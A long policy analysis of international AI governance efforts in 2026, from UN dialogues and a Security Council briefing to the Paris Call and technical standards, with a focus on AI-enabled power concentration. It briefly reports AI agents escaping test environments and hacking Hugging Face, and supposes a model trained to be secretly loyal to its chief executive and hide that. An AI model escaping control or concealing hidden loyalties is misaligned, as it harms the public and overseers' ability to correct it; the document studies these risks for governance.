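The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!.

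Scholars who compared the participants' statements found no common position on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye.

Leaving a phrase out of one speech is weak evidence of opposition. Japan has signed the Council of Europe treaty, which has human rights in its title. Still, the split would make it hard to agree on a rule against seizing power within a state. Such a rule would have to prohibit leaders from taking certain actions against courts, elections and political opponents, and some UN members already take those actions.

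Delegates agreed more readily that every country should have access to AI. Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI, a network for building AI capacity, a pledge on child safety and an initiative on environmental transparency. The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. Child protection stood out among its themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

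The second Dialogue will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact.

### The Security Council's meeting on frontier AI

The Security Council, unlike the Dialogue, can make decisions that bind every UN member. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026, France, as Council president that month, convened ministers for a briefing on frontier AI. This was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

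France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Concern had also grown after AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Bengio named concentration of power as one of three major threats that require international cooperation, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The company executives focused on the other two. Dario Amodei of Anthropic identified misuse and loss of control as the major risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards to measure what frontier models can do, and for faster incident reporting.

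Bengio also called for licensing frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. A licensing requirement could stop a company from building a system that nobody else can check. It would also let the issuing government favour a loyal company and shut out its competitors, so the design of the licensing body would matter a great deal.

Governments disagreed about who should make the rules for AI. The American representative rejected any move towards global governance, while the Chinese representative called for closer international cooperation. The Russian representative said each state should decide its own controls over AI, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in the Chinese-language article *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Under Russia's approach, a leader who used AI to seize power would also decide which controls applied.

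The Council has acted against coups before. In 1994 it authorised the use of force to restore Haiti's elected president, whom the army had overthrown. However, any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Council might therefore act against an AI-enabled coup in a small country that no permanent member protects, but it cannot restrain the United States or China, which are both permanent members and the two states most likely to dominate the others.

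### The call from Bridgetown

The government of Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown summit two months later. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society attended (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). Guterres's proposed framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. It would also help poorer countries put these into practice.

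Guterres urged member states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That schedule is demanding, since governments needed eleven months just to agree on the terms of two bodies without binding powers. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade member states to continue.

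The published outline does not mention concentration of power, but its independent evaluation and transparency requirements could be used to search models for secret loyalties and to make companies disclose their internal models, two of Forethought's safeguards. Negotiators would have to write both duties into the framework, since testing models only for dangerous biology and hacking skills would cover neither.

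### Whether power is leaving states

In a conversation with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, Guterres said that power used to shift among countries but is now leaving states and their institutions for "a small number of companies and persons". He added that the institutions created after the Second World War are not equipped for this.

The Panel's figures partly support him. Private companies build nine out of ten notable models, so they make many decisions that affect the public before any government sees the product. Most governments cannot examine those decisions afterwards either. According to the Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models.

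But some states have lost more power than others. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the digital rights advocate Nighat Dad as saying that only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow the technology down. The United States can regulate, tax and buy from the companies on its territory, while Barbados can do little about them. Guterres also said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies.

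His claim therefore describes most of the UN's members more convincingly than it describes the United States or China. The distinction affects which rules governments should want. If companies were the only danger, stronger governments would be the obvious remedy. Mottley sees no way to curb concentrated power unless governments are prepared to pass laws and regulate, which is probably true of company dominance. But if heads of government pose the largest risk, as the estimates in *Paths to extreme power concentration* suggest, new government powers over AI need checks of their own.

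### Mottley's demand for an off switch

Mottley made the summit's most specific proposal about power. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes and added that it had to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that an AI developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

The proposal is attractive because it does not depend on a treaty. A government could write the switch into its contracts. If a model runs on the supplier's computers abroad, the contract could let officials suspend every government account at once. Cutting off private users as well would require a national law and the help of local internet providers. If the model runs on computers inside the country, the government could order the operators to shut it down.

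Suppose the tax office, the main hospital and the ports of a small island all use agents from one company, and the agents begin to alter records without permission. The government can use the switch to stop the damage within minutes, but it then has to run all three without the agents. If it has no other supplier and has let its experienced staff go, ministers may hesitate to use the switch, and the company will know this when it next negotiates a price with the government. The switch is much more useful to a government that keeps a second supplier, or staff who can take over.

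A buyer's right to leave also does not stop a supplier, or the supplier's government, from cutting the buyer off. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, offer some protection against being cut off. The Panel notes that producers cannot revoke access to these models, but also that users can remove the safeguards. The switch would also not stop an agent that attacks a Barbadian bank from abroad on behalf of a foreign customer. That case needs a rule on who pays for the damage, which Mottley also supports.

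A leader could also misuse the switch. A president facing defeat could declare an emergency and cut off the AI tools that journalists, judges and opposition parties use, while keeping the security services' tools running. A better rule would let the government act immediately but require a court or parliament to confirm the decision within days. It would also apply to the government's own systems on the same terms.

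Small states would find it hard to obtain such terms alone, because a large AI company can do without a customer the size of Barbados. Several Caribbean or African governments would have more bargaining power if they bought together. The UN could help by publishing a model contract.

### Access for poorer countries

Many governments at the UN are more worried about having too little influence over AI than about having too much AI. According to UN figures cited by the Panel, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

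The summit's main document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI models, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power.

Greater capacity could help to limit concentration of power. 谭 reports that Mottley argued that a state unable to understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. A government with its own testers could check how a model behaves in local languages. The Panel finds that models produce unsafe answers more readily in these languages than in English. A government with access to computing power could switch to another model if a supplier made threats.

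McNeil objects that the UN's approach may strengthen the companies the UN worries about. A country can build its own data centre with local firms and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. If those companies also supply the Global Fund with computing power and expertise, they gain customers and influence in places they had not yet reached. McNeil concludes that the UN talks about reducing the concentration of the AI market but pursues a different goal, which is spreading AI.

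The objection is sound, though it applies to some kinds of help more than others. Free credits for one company's cloud service would deepen a country's dependence, while money it can spend with any supplier, training for its own evaluators, and computing power for open-weight models would reduce it. The Panel favours several measures that would reduce dependence, but it also recommends credits and preferential access to companies' models. Donors will largely decide how much of each kind of help countries receive.

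A regional pool of chips could free a government from foreign companies but also help it watch its own citizens, a difficulty McNeil does not address. Capacity-building mainly reduces the dominance of some states over others. Where courts and the press are weak, it could make it easier to seize power within a state, unless donors attach conditions on how governments use the equipment. Many governments would resent those conditions as interference.

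### What a forum without binding powers can change

Supporters of the UN process point first to its broad membership. Guterres said 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Without the UN, most of them would have to accept rules written by the countries and companies that build AI. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, considered the agreement on the two bodies a substantive step at a time when governments agree on little.

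The number of countries attending matters more for what they could do next than for the meeting itself, because attending does not guarantee influence over the result and two days of speeches a year will not restrain a company. They could vote together in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote and none has a veto. They could also adopt the same conditions for buying AI. Any member state can propose a resolution without waiting for the next Dialogue, as Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the two bodies, told Stokel-Walker.

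A General Assembly resolution would not be binding, but if nearly every government endorsed it, officers and officials could have more reason to expect others to resist a coup. The Assembly also decides whose delegates may represent a country. After Myanmar's army took power in 2021, the Assembly put off that decision, so the ousted government's ambassador kept the seat, but the army stayed in power. The power to decide who represents a country is weaker still against an elected president who gradually escapes the control of the courts and parliament, because that president's ambassador already has the seat.

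Critics doubt that the process will produce a useful text. The Center on International Cooperation observes that universal membership gives the UN its legitimacy but makes it difficult to agree on more than the minimum all members will accept. Oweke does not expect the UN to make a material difference in the short run. He says that AI companies have called for international action but "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN's discussions. A larger role for the UN would depend on convincing the American government, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

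The critics are right about the next year or two, at least for anything that requires the United States to accept limits. Their argument is weaker for tasks that need wide participation more than enforcement. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the UN concentrate on cross-border problems, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. A shared record of incidents could help prevent concentration of power if it included cases in which someone tampered with a model's loyalties or used AI to purge officials. Governments would rarely report themselves, so the record would also need to accept reports from companies, researchers and whistleblowers.

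The General Assembly can change the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that opens in September 2027. Oweke sees this as the chance to give them "more teeth". Before then, governments could take the smaller step of naming concentration of power as a priority at the New York Dialogue in May. This would require no new powers, but the governments that would have to agree include some of those most likely to abuse AI.

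## Voluntary declarations by governments and companies

Groups of willing governments and companies also agree on soft law outside the UN. A recent example is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

None of the main declarations directly addresses the danger of someone using AI to seize power. They come closest in clauses on democratic values, competition and access to AI. The Paris Call adds promises about whistleblowers, internal use of models and independent oversight, which could matter more than those clauses.

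### Democratic values, competition and access

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Under the principles, everyone who develops or operates AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and governments should adapt their regulations to encourage competition.

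In June 2019 the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles that repeat the phrase about democratic values. China and Russia, both G20 members, endorsed it too, which suggests that the phrase doesn't commit anyone to much.

The G7 addressed companies directly in its Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing models before and after release and reporting publicly on what the models can do. It tells companies not to develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, and it asks for safeguards against insider threats. Companies usually think of an insider threat as an employee who steals a model, but some of the same controls would work against an executive who wanted to make a model secretly loyal to them. For example, a company can require two people to approve any change to a model's training.

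Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code, in which companies answer a published questionnaire about their practices. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD does not audit the answers. Even so, a question about who can alter a model's training, and who would notice if they did, would let outsiders compare companies on this point.

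A series of AI summits has produced further declarations:

| Summit | Who endorsed the main declaration | What it includes on power |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Human rights, and help for developing countries to build AI capacity |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries, including the United States but not China, and the EU | Democratic values, the rule of law, and narrower gaps in access between countries |
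| Paris, February 2025 | More than 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | Avoiding market concentration, and equal access to AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Affordable access to the resources needed for AI |

Except for the G20 text, the declarations that commit to democratic values are ones China did not join. The New Delhi summit produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, but "democratic" there means that many countries should have access to AI, not that elections and courts should restrain the people who use it.

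The summits also came to focus less on danger. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the 2025 Paris meeting as a shift from safety to "action", which in practice meant adopting AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussion of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

Yet that summit also produced the clearest statement on company dominance, which explicitly calls for "avoiding market concentration." eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, describes the call as explicit and strong, but "strong" overstates it because the statement does not define market concentration or give anyone the job of preventing it.

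### What competition authorities have promised

In July 2024 the European Commission, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, and the two American competition agencies issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. They warned that a few firms could control the chips, data and expertise that everyone else needs, and that large technology companies could extend their existing power into AI. They were also concerned that a large company could use investments and partnerships to influence a smaller rival without buying it. The G7's competition authorities issued a joint statement on the same subject that October.

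The July statement favours fair dealing, products that work together, and choice for customers. It creates no new powers, and each authority still makes its own decisions. But these authorities can already investigate companies and challenge mergers, so the statement is backed by more enforcement power than the Paris clause.

Competition law generally does not punish a company for becoming dominant by making a better product, so an AI company that automated its own research and pulled far ahead of every rival might break no competition rule. Competition authorities also look for harm to customers and competitors, and could miss a company's growing hold over a government.

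### Who refused to sign in February 2025

HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports wide support for the Paris summit's statement. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* covers the two best-known refusals, by the United States and the United Kingdom, which had nearly opposite reasons.

Vice-President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech against foreign regulations that "tighten screws" on American technology companies. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* suggests that the statement's calls for inclusive AI and respect for international frameworks may have looked to some like ideological bias. The American position was therefore that the summit was promoting too much regulation.

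According to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*, the British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, objected that the statement ignored the agreement at Bletchley about the risks of AI smarter than humans. Neither government gave the clause on market concentration as its reason for refusing.

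The earlier summits had not produced binding rules either. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* links the widening divisions to geopolitical rivalry and the arrival of powerful open-weight models such as China's DeepSeek-R1. A government that wanted a more substantive text would probably have to start with a smaller group.

### How the Paris Call came about

Safety returned to the agenda in 2026. The G7 meetings that summer centred on child safety, but governments also discussed how to share information about AI incidents, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Hugging Face hack followed in July.

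On 21 September 2026, the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

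France, Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States and China had not signed at the launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that a missing signature did not necessarily mean opposition. This proved right for France, Britain and Japan, which all signed the Paris Call, the product of a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted seven weeks later.

Published lists of the signatories differ:

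- The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies and four civil society groups, among them LawZero, the AI safety organisation led by Yoshua Bengio.
- Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It names nine companies, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI, and no civil society groups.

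The declaration was still open for endorsement, which probably explains the extra countries. The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore had supported the September call but appear on neither list.

The Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the areas where participants want immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word. This makes little difference, because the commitments that follow do not provide for verification in any version. The September call proposed an international institution, whereas the Paris signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

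### The three commitments

The signatories first promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse, especially for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to build a public repository of test methods and results. The declaration does not mention tests for secret loyalties, though shared evaluation methods could one day include them.

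In the next commitment, on responsibility, all signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This promise has little effect where those authorities have no such standards. Governments also recognise a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

Developers make more detailed promises here. They promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to maintain ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already admits evaluators on its own terms may not have to change much. Internally, they accept the need for continuous risk management and for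 reporting lines that protect researchers, and promise to work on a governance structure with independent oversight.

The remaining commitment is to share information and warnings. Signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents, and to report serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and early signs of serious harm. Governments promise secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about "systemic risks" without fear of retaliation.

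### An engineer finds a secret loyalty

These promises would help against a company leader who tampers with a model, though each has a gap. Suppose an engineer at a company that signed the Paris Call is checking the training data for its next model. The company already uses an early version for research and for guarding its computers. The engineer finds thousands of examples that teach the model to take the chief executive's side in any dispute with the board, and to hide that it does so.

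The engineer could use the company's internal reporting line, but the chief executive may control the people who receive the reports. The government channel is more valuable because it bypasses them. The engineer would have to argue that the tampering is a systemic risk, a term the declaration does not define. The argument should succeed, since a frontier model that secretly serves one person could affect a whole country. Governments could remove the doubt by stating in advance that such tampering counts as a systemic risk.

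Location is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have their headquarters in the United States, whose government has not signed and so has not promised whistleblowers a channel for reporting concerns. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks. However, it defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, and a model that had been tampered with might not cause harm on that scale until it was too late. An engineer at Google DeepMind in London could be better placed, because Britain has signed. Google has not, but the promise to whistleblowers comes from governments.

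The Paris Call covers AI models during training and internal use, which fills a gap in the Council of Europe treaty, since the treaty may not reach a model that a company keeps to itself. But the Call only requires that the company be able to shut the model down. This is not enough when the person with the authority to do so wants the model running, so a board member or outside monitor would need that authority too.

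Incident reporting might not help either. The signatories want to share "AI control incidents", which normally means cases where a model has escaped its operators' control. A model that is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive is still under that person's control, so the company could truthfully report no incidents.

Independent oversight therefore matters a great deal, but it will add little if the chief executive can choose and dismiss the overseers. Overseers who could inspect the training data and report to a regulator or parliament without needing permission would provide much of the outside auditing that Forethought recommends. The declaration allows either arrangement, and companies promise only to be "working on" independent oversight.

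Even so, the signatures could matter inside the company. The engineer and any colleague deciding whether to help can point to the document the chief executive signed. Refusing an order is easier when everyone knows that the chief executive has publicly promised independent oversight.

The protection is much weaker if the tampering favours a president. If the security services asked the company to make the model put the president's orders above the law, anyone who reported this through a confidential government channel would be reporting it to the government that made the request. Telling another country's authorities could be a crime if the contract is secret. The Paris Call also places its detailed duties on developers and sets no limit on how a government may use the models it buys.

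It also does not restrain one state from dominating others. Smaller countries would gain access to test results, and perhaps earlier warning of dangerous capabilities, but no say over what the leading country does with its models.

### The missing signatories

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, although the US government did not sign. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Google, whose absence matters most among the companies because it has some of the most capable models and much of the computing power.

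The American absence fits the government's general approach. On 29 September, President Trump promised that the United States would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

At the White House's request, Google and Meta signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" there with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is only "morally binding" and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Each company promises internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. These external audits could be more useful than the Paris Call's vague promise of independent oversight if the auditors look for tampering as well as for models that hack.

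Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole effort, and said he would name someone to oversee the accord. An overseer chosen by the president might restrain a company but is unlikely to restrain the president, and could pressure companies to do the president favours.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

The best-known earlier pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signatories included Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, so the group was in some ways broader than the one in Paris. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

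*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published frameworks, all among the twenty signatories. The other eight had still not published one well after the deadline.

A published framework does not prove that a company follows it. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Nobody had the authority under the commitments to settle the dispute.

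*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about the voluntary pledges made to President Biden's White House in 2023. The average score was slightly above half the available points. The average for protecting models' trained parameters from theft was far lower, with 11 companies scoring zero. The study could count only public evidence, so some companies may have had good security that they did not describe.

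The months around the Hugging Face hack provide mixed evidence on whether OpenAI acts on safety concerns. OpenAI staff raised security concerns months earlier that went unheeded, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues report.

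Companies seem to keep promises more often when the result is public and fairly cheap, such as a published document. As far as outsiders can tell, they have done worse on security work that costs money and goes unseen. This is discouraging for the Paris Call, because its most useful promises on concentration of power concern what happens inside a company.

The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and most concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own. A model could pass every test for these risks and still be secretly loyal to a particular person or group, so even full compliance would not have solved the problem of concentration of power through AI.

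### Whether promises lead to law

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. The call sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc notes, and no deadlines or penalties. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for coordination that leaders made at the UN in September but argued that the situation requires practical solutions.

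The usual defense of voluntary texts is that they help bring about binding ones, and there is good evidence for this. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty both define AI in terms close to the OECD's. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks much like those that companies promised in Seoul. The White House accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

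Governments may also use a small agreement to start a larger one. Britain wants to take international standards for AI to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China, the two governments missing from Paris, are both G20 members, so this would bring the subject before them but also give each a chance to weaken the result.

But voluntary promises can also take the place of law. Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress cannot agree on. Companies that have promised to police themselves can argue that legislators should wait. Whether a declaration speeds up or delays a law depends on whether the legislature already wanted one.

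When laws follow voluntary declarations, they tend to omit the same risks. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are also the main concerns of the Paris Call. It does not cover a plan to use AI to escape elections or courts. Governments that want future laws to cover that risk would do well to add it to the declarations while they are still voluntary and easy to change.

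The Paris Call's signatories still have to build the evaluation framework and agree on how to classify incidents. They could include tests for secret loyalties in the framework and add attempts to tamper with a model's loyalties to the incident categories. Each government could also tell whistleblowers that "systemic risks" include the use of AI to seize power, whether by a company or by the government itself. For reports about the government, it would need to let whistleblowers go to parliament or an independent body instead of a ministry.

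## Technical standards and independent checks

The November 2026 Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, also published as the Paris Call, advocates common technical standards for evaluating frontier models. A good standard could turn a vague promise of oversight into something an auditor can check. The main AI standards so far deal with product safety and good management, not concentration of power. Some of the missing checks would be fairly easy to add, but auditors still have no reliable way to detect a secret loyalty in a model.

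### How a standard is made

Three organisations in Geneva publish many of the world's technical standards: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. ISO and the IEC share a committee on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as Britain's BSI and Germany's DIN. They nominate experts, many of them company employees, to the working groups that write the standards. The national bodies then comment on each draft and vote. At ISO, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the countries active in the committee support it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it.

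Whoever supplies the first draft of a standard has an advantage. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years. Shrishak says work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can shape the discussion from the start.

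The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It describes a management system under which a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and audit itself. An outside body can then certify the company. Its list of controls includes event logs and a way for staff to report concerns, both of which could help guard against a company leader misusing AI.

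But the company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and it can leave out a control if it gives a reason. The auditor checks that the company manages the risks it has identified. A company could therefore hold a certificate even if its chief executive, acting alone, can retrain its strongest model.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO standards are voluntary, but trade rules give governments a reason to adopt them. A World Trade Organization agreement requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that writes a different rule risks a trade dispute. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply more clearly to a police robot than to a model that a company sells as an online service.

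Governments can also set standards through procurement. A defence ministry could refuse to buy any model whose training one person can alter alone, and foreign suppliers would have to comply or lose the contract. Forethought recommends using procurement this way. But the government setting the terms may be the one planning to misuse the model, so it would be better for a legislature to write the terms into law.

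The EU AI Act gives standards more direct legal force. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write "harmonised standards" that add detail to the act's general requirements. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the act. A company may comply another way, but then it has to prove that it complies. The Commission acknowledged in February 2026 that harmonised standards form part of EU law once it has cited them.

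### The European standards so far

CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The delay helped persuade the EU to postpone rules its elected parliament had already passed for high-risk AI, which covers uses such as policing, courts and critical infrastructure. Most of those rules will now apply from December 2027, and the rest from August 2028.

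To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard could skip the final vote if national bodies supported it at the earlier comment stage. They would leave objections raised at that stage for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary.

The first harmonised standard for the act, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), appeared in October 2026. Usually called EN 18286, it sets out how companies should run a quality management system, mainly for high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is still a draft.

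| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managing AI in any organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023, but the Commission found it unsuitable for the act's quality management duty |
| Quality management for providers of AI systems | EN 18286 | Published in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to national bodies for comment in May 2026 |
| General-purpose models | None | The Commission had not requested any by October 2026 |

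The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose because of "foundational differences" over what risk means. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. This difference matters for concentration of power because a chief executive's plan to gain control over a government might pose no risk to the company's objectives as that executive sees them.

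The gap for general-purpose models matters even more because these include the frontier models that could best help someone seize power. The Commission instead points developers of these models to a voluntary Code of Practice. Following the Code can help a company show that it complies, but the company gets the legal presumption of compliance only by following a harmonised standard.

### Who writes the European standards

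A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, writes the standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who said online that they took part, of whom 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society groups. But the Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

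Neither figure is reliable. The first counts only people who advertise their role, and the second depends on how members described themselves. The committee's internal list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and consultants don't have to name their clients. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and then turned out to have the same line manager.

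The Commission argues that standards need industry's technical knowledge and that companies are their main users. It also notes that a small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management. These are fair reasons to include companies, but not to hide who they are. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed an inquiry into the process without finding maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness.

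Participants who hide who employs them would be a particular problem for a standard on concentrated power, because the standard would restrict the leaders of the companies they work for. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. Companies might accept a duty to "consider" who can change a model, but resist a rule that stops the chief executive from changing it alone. Large companies could also favour checks that smaller rivals cannot afford, which would make their dominance more likely. The Commission proposed changes in October 2026 to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

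### Chinese proposals on facial recognition

The ITU's members are governments, but companies can also take part. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, citing leaked documents, that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) explains that the motive is commercial, because a standard that matches how Chinese products already work gives Chinese companies a head start. The ITU had already accepted a standard for street lights that resembled one of ZTE's products, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019).

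The facial recognition proposals covered more than equipment compatibility. One draft would have required systems to store features such as race and skin colour, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. The proposals also described how police and employers could use the systems, and human rights lawyers objected that this was policy rather than engineering. Few human rights experts attend ITU meetings to raise such objections.

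A standard like this could help a ruler seize power within a state, because it would let cameras and databases from different suppliers work together as one system for tracking opponents. It would probably matter most in developing countries. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* notes that these countries more often adopt ITU standards as policy.

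ITU standards are voluntary, and a leaked proposal shows what companies wanted rather than what governments adopted. ITIF's *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), from an American think tank, argues that technical standards are not laws and that WTO principles for making them offer a safeguard against harmful proposals. Those principles include openness and consensus, which protect people only if someone who understands the danger takes part in setting the standards. ITIF itself urges governments that respect human rights to be vigilant at the ITU.

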